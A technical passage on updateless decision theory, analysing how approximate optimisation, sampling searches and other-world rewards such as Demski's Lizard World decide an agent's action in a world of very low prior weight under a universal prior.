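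Lexicographic probabilities would give W less influence on the rest of the policy. With a weight of 2^-40, the 0.7 at stake in W can outweigh a loss elsewhere that lowers V by less than 6.4 × 10^-13. If W appeared only in the second distribution on the list, it could not outweigh even the smallest loss under the first. The response to o would be A in either case.

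## Checking how much an approximate search leaves undecided

An agent that stops searching once its policy is almost the best available may leave its action in W undecided. The exact maximiser preferred action A, worth 0.9 in W, to action B, worth 0.2, because A's ex ante value was higher by 6.4 × 10^-13. A search that accepts any policy within 10^-9 of the highest V will accept B as readily as A.

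A policy can be almost the best in two senses. It is *ex ante ε-optimal* if its value before any observation is within ε of the best achievable. It is *conditionally ε-optimal* if its value after each possible observation is within ε of the best achievable. When ε is zero and the response to an observation affects no other worlds, the observation's prior weight cancels and the two standards agree. For any ε above zero, they can differ, most of all for observations with the smallest prior weight.

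### How much a policy can lose after one observation

Let L(o) be the policy's loss after o, meaning the expected utility of the best response given o minus that of the policy's own response. Suppose again that the response matters only in worlds where the agent sees o. Replacing it with the best response then raises V by P(o) × L(o). V was already within ε of the maximum, so the rise cannot exceed ε, and therefore

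L(o) ≤ ε / P(o)

This bound cannot be improved in general, because one can start from the exactly optimal policy and worsen only the response to o until V has fallen by ε.

With utilities between 0 and 1, no loss exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no possible loss once P(o) is at or below ε. For ε = 10^-9, P(o) reaches that level at about 30 bits, since 2^-30 is about 9.3 × 10^-10.

| Weight of o | Largest loss allowed after o, for ε = 10^-9 |
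|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 0.000001 |
| 2^-20 | 0.001 |
| 2^-25 | 0.034 |
| 2^-30 | 1 (the formula gives 1.07) |
| 2^-40 | 1 (the formula gives 1,100) |

Any response in W passes, including one that gives the worst outcome. Ruling out B would take an ε below 6.4 × 10^-13, and every extra bit in the description halves the tolerance needed. Even if its search is otherwise perfect, a program that adds up V in standard 64-bit floating point rounds away the contributions of worlds with descriptions longer than 50-odd bits, because a number near 0.5 in this format cannot change by much less than 10^-16.

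The tolerance is also a budget for the whole policy. If no response affects the payoff after any other observation, the weighted losses add up:

Σ P(o) L(o) ≤ ε

With ε = 10^-9, a policy can fail completely in at most about 1,100 worlds of W's weight. By its own prior, the agent has at most one chance in a hundred million of making an observation after which the policy loses more than 0.1. For example, the observer who has flipped a coin forty times can accept a favourable bet worth 0.1. A policy that always declines the bet is far outside the tolerance, but one that declines it after only 11,000 of the 1.1 trillion possible records is within it.

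So the tolerance allows a search to neglect W but doesn't force it to, and whether the search picks B in W depends on how it works. A search that looks for short rules covering many observations may respond well in W by accident, because an exception for W would make the rule longer. A search that fills in a table, starting with the most probable observations and stopping when there is little value left to gain, will leave the entry for W unchanged.

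### Discounting in place of prior weight

Game theory has the same gap, with time in place of probability. A player with *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, values a payoff t periods away at δ^t times its size. In 1980 Roy Radner defined an approximate equilibrium in which no player, after any history, can gain more than ε by switching strategy, with the gain discounted back to the start of the game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, call this the ex ante version. In their own *contemporaneous* version, they measure the gain at the moment the player would switch.

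Their first example is a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each period from 0 to N. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Both players follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on.

If δ is high enough, the threat of retaliation deters defection in every period except the last, after which no one can retaliate. A player who defects in period N gets 3 instead of 2. This gain of 1 is worth δ^N at the start, so the trigger strategies pass Radner's test if δ^N is below ε. With these payoffs, δ = ½ is just high enough to deter earlier defection, and if N = 40, the gain from defecting in the last period is worth 2^-40 at the start, which is also the weight of W. If the players are more patient, the game has to be longer.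 For δ = 0.99 and ε = 10^-9, N has to be at least 2,062.

Under the contemporaneous test, the same gain counts as 1, so for any ε below 1 both players must defect in the last period. Cooperating in the second-to-last period therefore earns no later reward, and defecting there also gains 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the only contemporaneous equilibrium is for both players to defect throughout.

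Here the looser standard helps the players, since it lets them cooperate for the whole game. That benefit comes from having an opponent who responds. Another of the examples has only one player, who chooses L or R in every period. R ends the game with a payoff of −1, and L continues it at no cost, so the best plan is to choose L forever. Now consider the plan of choosing L before period τ and R from then on. Its cost at the start is δ^τ, which is within ε whenever

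τ ≥ ln ε / ln δ

For δ = ½ and ε = 10^-9, τ can be 30, as in the calculation with bits, because each period halves the importance of a payoff just as each bit halves a world's weight. In period 30, the player gives up a full unit of utility for nothing, so the plan fails the contemporaneous test for every ε below 1.

Making ε smaller helps, but it doesn't always remove the problem. Mailath and colleagues prove that in a finite game, once ε is small enough, both tests accept the same unrandomised strategies, those that are optimal after every history. It is enough for ε to be smaller than the smallest loss a mistake can cause, discounted from the end of the game. In infinite games where the distant future matters little, they prove that ex ante equilibria can converge only to exact ones as ε shrinks to zero. In the one-player game, the pointless choice of R therefore moves later and later,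 but it remains for every positive ε. A universal prior behaves like the infinite game. It has no smallest weight, so although some ε is small enough for W, no positive ε is small enough for every world.

Leike and Hutter use this slack to show that simple agents can score nearly as well as AIXI, the updating agent with a universal prior. One such agent follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, then repeats one arbitrary action forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total discounted reward is scaled to at most 1, this agent's value, measured from the start, is at most δ^k below AIXI's. For δ = 0.99, a table covering 2,062 steps brings the agent within 10^-9 of AIXI's ex ante value, even though it no longer reacts to anything once the table ends.

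Another reason to prefer the contemporaneous test is its link to uncertainty about the exact payoffs, which is often why people accept an approximate optimum. Mailath and colleagues show that if a strategy profile is exactly optimal after every history in some game with nearly the same payoffs, it passes the contemporaneous test. The converse holds for strategies without randomisation. This kind of uncertainty cannot justify a policy that chooses B in W, because small errors in the utilities would not remove B's disadvantage of 0.7.

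Even when gains are measured at the moment of choice, the result depends on how later payoffs are combined. Radner had considered a variant that measured gains this way but averaged payoffs over all the remaining periods. With 1,000 periods left, a single gain of 1 averages only 0.001 per period, so cooperation passes the test again until the end is near.

### The same test for improbable events

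In W the small factor is a probability, so the closest counterpart is a definition in Myerson and Reny's *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (2020). In a *conditional ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, given any set of signals that has positive probability. An ordinary ε-equilibrium requires this only before any signals arrive. As Myerson and Reny note, a player in an ordinary ε-equilibrium may therefore be able to gain more than ε after an event that is improbable enough. For example, choosing B in W passes the ordinary test at ε = 10^-9 but fails the conditional one at any ε below 0.7.

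The conditional test still doesn't check choices that follow events of probability zero. In one of Myerson and Reny's games, chance draws a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees it and names a number, and player 2 sees both and also names one. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both players name numbers at random, whatever they see. If player 1 matched the drawn number, player 2 could guarantee a payoff of 1 by repeating it. But this match has probability zero, so the conditional test never examines what player 2 does after it. Myerson and Reny address this with trembles, which they apply to chance as well as to the players. Under a universal prior, the conditional test reaches W without trembles.

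### Searching by drawing worlds at random

The slack is not only a matter of definitions. A natural way to approximate V is to draw a large sample of worlds from the prior and choose the policy with the best average utility across the sample. The chance that a billion draws all miss W is

(1 − 2^-40)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.9991

or more than 99.9%. If no other world in the sample shows the agent o either, then the average is the same whatever the policy does after o. The search has found a tie that does not exist under the full prior, and some arbitrary convention, such as taking the first action on the list, decides between A and B. An even chance of including W would take about 760 billion draws.

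In the remaining 0.09% of cases, W appears in the sample and typically counts for one billionth of the average, about 1,100 times its true weight. The search then picks A if it optimises exactly over the sample and no other sampled world shows o. But it also gives W too much weight relative to the other worlds, so it might give up more in ordinary worlds than W's true weight justifies. The estimates are right on average over many samples, but that helps little when an agent draws only one sample before fixing its policy.

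A billion draws also give much less accuracy than assumed so far. For utilities between 0 and 1, the typical error in estimating one policy's value from a billion independent draws can be as large as 1.6 × 10^-5, which corresponds to a weight of about 2^-16. Comparing policies on the same draws cancels some of this error, but two policies that differ only after an observation missing from the sample still get the same estimate.

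### Why an updating predictor does better

Low weight is less of a problem for updating on evidence, even though W starts with the same 2^-40. For a predictor that updates a universal prior, the total error grows in proportion to the description length K, while 1/P(o) grows like 2^K.

Suppose the data are a fixed sequence that a K-bit program generates. At each step, let the error be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that actually came next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound

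total error ≤ K ln 2

where the total runs over all steps, even infinitely many. For K = 40 this is about 27.7.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a short proof that the total error is at most K ln 2. For any probability p above zero, 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the total error is at most the sum of −ln p over all the steps. That sum is −ln of the product of the probabilities. The product is the prior probability of the whole sequence, which is at least 2^-K, so the sum is at most K ln 2.

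If the symbols are bits and the predictor always guesses the more probable value, it can be wrong at most 40 times. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, because at least that much was on the wrong value. The weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the true program's 2^-40. Leike and Hutter state this limit of K errors for deterministic binary sequences.

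If the data are drawn from a computable distribution μ, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the expected total error is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the description length of μ.

These results depend on averaging over all the hypotheses. Minimum description length (MDL) takes less computation because it predicts with only the hypothesis that currently gives the best combination of brevity and fit. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* shows that the error bound then rises from the logarithm of 1/w to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and that this bound cannot be improved in general. For a weight of 2^-40, the bound rises from 27.7 to about 1.1 trillion. An approximate method that updates can therefore lose the advantage too if it drops the averaging.

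If its guesses affected nothing else, an exactly optimal updateless agent would make the same predictions as the updating one, so the bound would cover it too. An agent that is optimal only to within an ex ante tolerance need not satisfy the bound. Suppose utility in W is the long-run share of bits the agent predicts correctly. A policy that gets every bit wrong there lowers V by at most 9.1 × 10^-13, well within a tolerance of 10^-9. The updating predictor's bound limits its errors inside W without multiplying them by W's prior weight.

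The bound applies only to prediction. As the example of the dogmatic prior showed, an updating agent can follow a poor policy forever, however well it predicts.

### Requiring a good response after every observation

The most direct remedy is to require conditional ε-optimality. A conditional tolerance of 0.1 would rule out B in W, and also in a world of 1,000 bits. But a program may be unable to meet this requirement.

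In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define ε-optimality in this way, as a condition on every history. They then construct a universal prior under which no single program can compute such a policy for agents of every finite lifetime, even with ε as large as 1/9. The prior gives one environment four times the weight of an ordinary universal mixture. This environment behaves like the mixture until the agent has observed n − 1 ones followed by a zero. One action then gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Because of the environment's larger weight, the better action leads by at least 1/8 whatever the mixture contributes, so a policy within 1/9 of the best must choose correctly for every n. A program that computed such a policy could therefore be used to decide which programs halt, which no program can do in general.

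Ex ante ε-optimality avoids this trouble because it doesn't require correct answers to most of the questions. A table of correct answers for the first few values of n may be enough, because the later histories have little weight. That small weight makes the standard easy to satisfy, but it also leaves choices in W unconstrained.

The impossibility result uses a specially built universal machine, so it does not show that every universal prior is this hard to handle. But Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable for any universal machine. They also show that, for finite lifetimes, a program can approach a conditionally ε-optimal policy in the limit. The program eventually stops revising its answer but gives no signal that it has stopped, so a practical agent would have to act on an answer that might still change. Conditional ε-optimality is therefore more useful as a standard for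 judging a search than as a guarantee.

### Working out the response on arrival

A remedy that takes less computation is to postpone the calculation. The agent leaves the entry for o blank and compares the possible responses only if it sees o. It can then ignore every world that its response cannot affect and measure the differences relative to the weight of the remaining worlds. In W the comparison is 0.9 against 0.2, so an error of a few percent does not change the choice. A tolerance of 0.1 on this scale corresponds to an ex ante tolerance of 0.1 × 2^-40, which the agent obtains without calculating V to thirteen decimal places.

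The prior stays fixed, as it already did in Dai's UDT 1.0. In delayed updating, the agent instead conditions the prior on evidence.

Waiting saves work only if the agent uses o to guide the search. If it draws worlds from the prior and discards those that don't match o, it keeps only one draw in 1.1 trillion and is no better off than before. It has to start from o and look for short programs that produce it, which is a different problem, though also hard.

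The remedy also has the same fault that the two-room game exposed in UDT 1.0, because it works out each response separately. The agent must rescale by the total weight of all the worlds that the response affects. Suppose a predictor in a world of weight ½ reacts to what the agent would do after seeing o. That world has about 550 billion times W's weight, so an agent that rescales by W's weight alone will leave out nearly everything at stake. For a response that matters only in W, working it out on arrival is the best of the three remedies, because it gives the agent the right action at an ordinary level of precision.

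### Fixing general rules early and details late

When responses have to fit together, the agent can fix a general rule in advance and fill in the details as needed. Even a crude search can show that "work out the odds and accept favourable bets" has a much higher V than "decline every bet". The better rule gives a good response even after histories that the search did not cover.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, worked out a version of this for agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. It uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The probabilities are prices in a simulated market, where traders bet on which statements will turn out to be true. The agent makes its decision in two steps:

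1. It runs the inductor for a short time, to stage f(n), and uses those early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later state as its input and returns an action.
2. It runs the inductor for much longer, to stage n, and gives the result to the chosen policy, which picks the action.

The function f determines how early the agent commits to a policy. Suppose Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging is a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. If the early stage cannot yet compute the digit, paying looks worthwhile, and the agent keeps to that policy after the later stage computes it.

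The method also handles a problem in which a predictor with less computing power than the agent puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize alone. An agent that uses all its computing power before choosing can work out what the predictor did and will then take both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the box empty. But if the agent decides in the short early stage to take only the box, and the predictor can simulate that stage, the predictor fills the box.

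Demski called the approach "just a dirty trick" because its success depends on choosing f well, and the method gives no way to do so. If f grows slowly, the agent is updateless about more facts, but its policy comes from probabilities that may be nearly worthless. A faster-growing f gives better probabilities, but the agent may by then have learned the fact it should have ignored. An earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, had asked how early a stage can be trusted to control later ones. It proposed making decisions at the earliest stage that can make them sensibly, but had no definition of "sensibly".

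Suppose that working out each response on arrival is worth 0.9 and following a fixed default is worth 0.6. Suppose also that the early stage gives probability q to a predictor that reduces the value to 0 for any agent that works out its responses. Working them out is then worth 0.9 × (1 − q), which beats the default only if q is below one third. An early stage with q = 0.4 therefore chooses the default. If more thought would have lowered q to 0.001, the agent loses almost 0.3 in every situation it meets, and the later stage cannot correct this because the chosen policy ignores its results.

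A commenter on Demski's post suggested adding more stages, each of which would decide how to use the next. Another replied that this adds protection against learning too much too soon but also gives the first stage more chances to make silly decisions, so the trade-off remains. A similar problem comes up in the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected there that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but answered that the earlier self still has to decide how far later actions should depend on later information. No rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs at the time, and the agent has to decide using its prior, before it has learned whether such dependence is a good idea.

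The agent also can't avoid the problem by planning for everything. An observation is *plannable* if a policy can list a response to it in advance, which is usually true of what the agent sees in its environment. *Unplanned* observations influence what the agent does, but its policy has no entry for them. The main examples are the results of the agent's own calculations while it is choosing a policy. In the two-stage method, the early inductor's probabilities are unplanned because the agent simply acts on them when it picks the policy.

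An agent could plan for such results by listing a response to every answer that a calculation might give. But this makes the table of responses far larger, and filling it in requires new calculations whose results the agent hasn't planned for. At some point the agent has to act on a result without having planned how to react to it.

The figures for W are results of this sort. The agent learns that A is worth 0.9 and B only 0.2 by calculating the consequences of each. A plan made before that calculation could include the instruction "choose A in W" only by luck, but it can include the instruction to do the calculation on seeing o and then take the better action. If the response matters only in W, the agent loses nothing by waiting until then to decide. But if a predictor in a more probable world is already reacting to what the agent would do in W, the agent may have good reason to settle the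 response at the early stage, however little it knows then.

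## Checking whether more probable worlds dictate the response

A predictor in a more probable world can settle what an updateless agent does in W. Let H be a world of weight q where the agent never sees o, but where a predictor works out how the agent would respond to o and adds b to the utility if the response would be B. In a world of weight p, where the agent does see o, choosing B instead of A costs c. Switching from A to B then changes the ex ante value by

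V(B) − V(A) = qb − pc

so the agent chooses B whenever qb exceeds pc. In counterfactual mugging, p and q are both ½, b is $10,000 and c is $100.

For W, p is 2^-40. Let c be 1, its highest possible value, so that B turns the best outcome in W into the worst. If H has a weight of 2^-20, B has the higher expected utility under the prior whenever b is above 2^-40 / 2^-20 = 2^-20, or about one millionth of the utility scale. An updating agent that sees o discards H and chooses A.

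Here B has the higher ex ante value, so a more precise search only makes the agent more certain to choose it. This failure differs from the arbitrariness of an approximate search, where A had the higher ex ante value and a more precise search would have found it. With a tolerance of 10^-9, a search can overlook the predictor in H when b is below about 0.001, which leaves the response in W arbitrary.

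*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a looser version of the separability condition. A branch is the set of worlds that share an observation. An updateless agent still acts like an updating one in a branch if its choice there has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on the probability of each branch. Whether an effect is negligible depends on the branch's weight. An outside effect of 10^-9 on V hardly matters to a choice in a branch of weight ½, but it is about 1,100 times as large as everything at stake in W.

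### How conduct in one world can matter in another

*Cross-world dependence* means that what the agent would do in one world changes what happens, or what is valued, in another. *Geometric UDT*, a post by Abram Demski, points out that a good proxy for the other world, such as a detailed simulation, is enough to create this dependence, so no signal has to pass between the worlds. In one of its examples, Omega simulates a different world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what happens there. An agent that cares only about puppies in Omega's world therefore has a reason to care how it would act in the simulated one. The same dependence arises without a simulation when a hypothesis assigns value directly to what happens in other worlds.

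Which worlds matter depends on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice flips, then makes the real flip. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, depending on whether the agent would have paid on heads.

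Suppose the agent sees twenty practice flips all land heads, which makes the probability of heads on the next flip 21/22. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same twenty flips, paying costs $10 × 21/22, or about $9.55, on average and gains $100 × 1/22, or about $4.55, so the updateless agent refuses. It pays only when the practice flips make the probability of heads less than 10/11, so it uses them just as it would if it had updated on them.

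Omega might instead pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying, summed over every set of practice flips it could have seen. Paying after twenty heads would then also raise the chance of getting the $100 in worlds where the practice flips came out differently. Divided by the probability of seeing twenty heads, the gain is $100 × ½ = $50, because tails has a prior probability of one half, and the cost is still $9.55. The agent therefore pays regardless of how the practice flips came out.

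### Lizard World

Decision problems usually give the agent a prior that contains only the problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that a real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so its prior must contain much more. Anyone who says that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging is assuming that nothing else in this larger prior gives it a reason to refuse.

In Demski's counterexample, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and greatly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's. They ignore only how the policy treats their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks it for money. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the policy of paying, the updateless agent refuses. If the mugging is certain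 to take place on Earth, with the original stakes, paying is worth $4,950 there. Since the two worlds have equal weight, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse.

The agent still acts for the sake of Lizard World even if its records leave no doubt that it is on Earth. Demski concluded that a broad prior will probably stop an updateless agent from learning. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior such as the universal one gives some weight to many strange worlds, so the agent will end up obeying random commands from the imaginary inhabitants of worlds like Lizard World.

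These lizards reward refusing, which is the best action for an agent that has already seen tails because it saves $100. The loss from refusing comes when Omega's coin lands heads. Other lizards could reward anything, such as always taking the last option on a list, and in W that option might be B.

The example also depends on Lizard World's 50% weight. If Lizard World had a weight of 2^-20 and Earth had nearly all the rest, the reward would have to exceed $4,950 × 2^20, or about $5.2 billion. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, no reward would be large enough if more than a millionth of the scale were at stake on Earth. If the same lizards could tie the reward to the response in W, they could determine that response with a reward of a millionth of the scale.

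### Whether opposite rewards cancel

A commenter on Demski's essay objected that the lizards have a systematic effect only if they outweigh anti-lizards, who penalise whatever the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He instead claimed that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world does.

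A similar objection appears in the debate over Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God makes belief worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Martin's "perverse master" of 1983, a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted this reply to the original wager, because it is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel. He argued that with huge but finite stakes, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly, or tiny differences between them would decide what the agent does. The stakes in other worlds need not be huge to determine the response in W, because W adds so little to V.

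To see how exact the cancellation must be, let R be the total reward that other worlds offer for B, with each reward multiplied by the weight of its world, and let S be the same total for A. The agent chooses A in W only if

R − S < pc

With A worth 0.9 and B worth 0.2, the right-hand side is 6.4 × 10^-13. If lizards and anti-lizards each have weight 2^-20 and offer rewards of about 1, the two sides must match to within about seven parts in ten million. For a world with a 1,000-bit description, they must match to about one part in 10^295. If S is larger than R, the agent chooses A whatever happens in W, so it gets the right answer by luck.

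A universal prior gives more weight to whichever world has the shorter description, so the agent can't assign lizards and anti-lizards equal probability just because it has no reason to expect one more than the other. Description lengths are whole numbers of bits, so two worlds have either exactly the same weight or weights that differ by at least a factor of two. If the lizards take 20 bits to describe and the anti-lizards take 21, the difference between their weights is 2^-21, more than 500,000 times the weight of W. Adding more pairs might shrink or enlarge the imbalance, but there is no general reason for the total to come within 10^-12 of zero.

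Leike and Hutter's indifference prior exactly cancels the rewards from elsewhere, but it also cancels the ordinary consequences of the agent's actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer A in W either. A helpful prior would have to cancel only the rewards from elsewhere.

For an updating agent, evidence can upset a balance that held at the start. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless the agent gives him five dollars. A commenter on the post argued that paying is as likely to cause the harm as to prevent it, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. An updateless agent can react to what a mugger says, but evidence never changes the weights it gives to the lizards and anti-lizards. Whether they balance depends only on the prior, and nothing the agent learns will correct an imbalance.

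### Updating agents and imagined gods

Wei Dai replied to Demski that updating agents can have the same problem. Suppose an agent assigns a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. The agent will avoid apples all its life, and updating will not help, because the world looks the same whether or not this god exists. Dai asked why a reasonable prior would not solve both problems by giving such gods a low probability.

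The dogmatic prior supports Dai's point. It makes AIXI follow a poor policy to avoid an endless punishment that it never observes. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy it has followed so far is the only optimal one under some universal prior. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to depend on the prior.

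Demski accepted that updating agents have this problem, which he called the heaven/hell problem, but argued that updateless agents have it too and also face Lizard World. For an updating agent, he said, evidence can lower the probability of imagined gods, and a simplicity prior can penalise them for their longer descriptions or let them gain probability only when there is good reason. Designers can also correct the agent's estimates of value directly. In Demski's view, none of this helps against the lizards, because only their prior weight matters. Evidence and corrections leave that weight unchanged, and a simplicity prior does not especially penalise them.

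The two problems differ in what the agent can observe. Life on Earth looks the same with or without Dai's god, but it does not look like Lizard World. An updating agent can therefore rule out Lizard World by looking around, while an updateless agent still gives it its original weight after doing so.

Suppose adding a god to W who rewards B after death takes 20 more bits. An updating agent that sees o considers this version about a million times less likely than plain W, so the reward would have to be about a million times the utility lost by choosing B. That is impossible, because the loss is 0.7 and utilities lie between 0 and 1. An updateless agent dismisses this god for the same reason, since W's weight cancels from the comparison. But for the updateless agent, lizards in a separate world of weight 2^-20 would need to offer a reward of only about a millionth of the loss.

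Dai's suggestion of a reasonable prior therefore works better for some worlds than for others. A weight of 2^-20 is low enough to make the lizards irrelevant to most choices on Earth. But to guarantee that they don't change the choice in W, the prior would have to give them less than 0.7 × 2^-40, so they would need a longer description than W.

### Whether long descriptions protect W

The lizards' description would plausibly be that long, because they must have some way of picking out W to reward a particular response in it. If their world's description has to include W's, it will be at least about as long as W's. *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post by Yudkowsky, notes that 20 bits are enough to make a hypothesis a million times less probable.

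The argument can be made more exact. Suppose the program for H simulates W. One can then describe W by giving the program for H, followed by e bits that say where in H to find W. Ignoring a small constant, W's description is at most e bits longer than H's, so

q ≤ 2^e × p

If H simulates only W, e is close to zero and H cannot be much heavier than W. The lizards would then have to offer about as much as the response gives up. For H to be a million times heavier than W, finding W inside H must take about 20 bits, as it would if H simulated a million worlds.

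This defence works against lizards who care about W in particular, but not against lizards who reward a general trait, such as always taking the usual action, because a short description of the trait covers W without mentioning it. Demski raised this possibility in his reply to Dai. He added that if utilities are bounded, spreading rewards over many worlds arguably weakens the incentive in each, unless the lizards reward only agents who show the trait everywhere.

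Suppose the lizards' world has a weight of 2^-20, and they reward the agent in proportion to the prior weight of the situations in which it shows the trait, up to a total of 1. If showing the trait means choosing B in W, choosing A there reduces the reward by 2^-40, which lowers V by 2^-20 × 2^-40 = 2^-60. But choosing A also adds 0.7 × 2^-40 to V through the outcome in W, which is far more than the loss, so the agent chooses A. W's weight is a factor in both the loss and the gain, so it cancels again.

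Now suppose the lizards pay 1 for a perfect record and nothing otherwise. A single lapse in W lowers V by 2^-20, about 1.5 million times what the agent gains there, so an agent that shows the trait everywhere else will show it in W too. However, an updateless agent compares whole policies, and a perfect record may also be costly in other worlds. If the trait costs c in worlds with a total weight of T, the agent accepts the lizards' terms only if

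qb > Tc

With b = 1 and c = 0.7, T has to be below about 1.4 × 10^-6. Always taking the last option on a list would do harm in many ordinary worlds, so the agent gives up the reward and is free to choose A in W. Always taking the usual action may do very little harm in ordinary worlds. If W has a peculiar law that makes the usual action harmful there and almost nowhere else, T is close to 2^-40, and a reward of a millionth is again enough to make the agent choose B.

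### Whether the prior's reason is a good one

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic defends the updateless agent. The critic argues that such an agent departs from the best play in its own part of the game only when it has a good reason, and that a rule forcing it to learn would make it ignore that reason. This is a strong defence if the prior is accurate. An agent with a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World is right to care about the lizards' reward, and an agent choosing a policy for both H and W is a million times more likely to end up in H.

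Demski answered that a reason that comes from the prior need not be a good reason. In a thought experiment, we stipulate that the prior is accurate, for example that Omega's coin is fair. A broad prior has no such guarantee and contains a lot of nonsense. The critic replied that an agent must trust its own prior, because that is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski objected that people often expect someone else's beliefs, or their own later ones, to be more accurate than their present ones, even though they can't yet say what those beliefs are. But, as the critic pointed out, an agent that trusts its later beliefs will already use them once it learns what they are. An updateless agent's prior still determines how much it relies on them.

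Demski's answer is especially strong for a universal prior because, as with No-mega, switching to another machine can reverse the verdict. If the new machine gives the anti-lizards the shorter description, the agent's response in W changes from B to A, although nothing in W or the evidence has changed. The lizards hardly seem a good reason for choosing B if that choice depends on a programming convention.

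One could also keep the updateless theory and look for a better prior. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* expressed doubt that any prior is safe without nearly perfect knowledge of our universe, but suggested constructing one under which almost all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. Demski considered limiting cross-world dependence within the prior. Let P_0 be the agent's prior and P_n what it would become after n updates. His condition, *learning-UDT*, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under P_n. For any n, the agent's decisions must therefore eventually be optimal under both P_0 and P_n. This is possible only if the two come to recommend the same actions, so the lizards' influence would have to fade. Demski left open whether any prior rich enough for learning satisfies the condition.

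The critic objected that reality may not limit such dependence, in which case the proposal amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski conceded that reality does not rule out Lizard Worlds, but gave two reasons to study the limit anyway. One is that theories of learning already rely on similar assumptions. An agent that might fall into a deadly trap cannot safely explore, so theorists often assume there are no traps, even though they know real environments contain some.

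The other reason is that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many correlations between worlds at a time. It has no reason to choose B in W until it has worked out that someone in H is predicting its response. This protects W from lizards whose interest in it takes a long calculation to discover. It protects W less from lizards who reward a simple general trait, because an agent that searches the shortest descriptions first will find those lizards early.

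## Deciding whether the neglect is a fault

An agent that has seen o and chooses B for a reward in H gives up 0.7 of the utility scale in W, the world it is in. Whether that is a mistake depends on what W's weight of 2^-40 means. If the weight measures how much the agent cares about W, the agent has given up little that it cares about. If the weight is a belief about which world is real, the belief was badly wrong, and the agent still acts on it after seeing the evidence.

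We cannot tell from the agent's choices which reading is right. V multiplies each weight by a utility, and only the product affects what the agent does. Suppose one agent gives W a weight of 2^-40 and utilities between 0 and 1, while another gives it a weight of ½ and utilities between 0 and 2^-39. If their products match in W and in all other worlds, the two agents always act alike. Yet the first thinks W is almost impossible, while the second thinks it is as likely as not but hardly cares about it.

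### Weights as degrees of caring

Wei Dai compared four readings of probability in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). On the first, only one world is real, and a world's weight is the belief that it is the real one. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and the weight is a belief about which of them one is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others. On the fourth, which Dai leaned towards, all possible worlds are real, and a world's weight is how much one cares about it.

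Dai's reason was that every reading has to start from some arbitrary distribution. A prior held before any evidence should express total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information, such as the choice of universal machine. Dai argued that an informed prior from evolution doesn't avoid the problem, because we can trust it only so far as evolution resembles updating, and then evolution needs a starting prior too. Arbitrariness may be acceptable in values in a way that it is not in beliefs. Dai admitted that his reading might only add another hard problem to those people already have about values.

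*Towards a New Decision Theory* already contained this idea. The agent's code in that paper includes a list of programs that "it cares about", and a probability distribution over them is one way to represent its preferences. Dai added that an agent might have direct preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. Such an agent can give weight to H without believing that H exists.

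On this reading, nothing in W needs repair. Suppose H has a weight of 2^-20 and offers a reward of 0.001 for B. Choosing B raises V by 9.5 × 10^-10 and lowers it by 6.4 × 10^-13, so the gain is about 1,500 times the loss. The agent learns where it is acting when it sees o, but this gives it no reason to care more about that place. Similarly, a health official who values all citizens equally does not start to value fifty villagers above the rest of the country just because she is certain that she is in their village.

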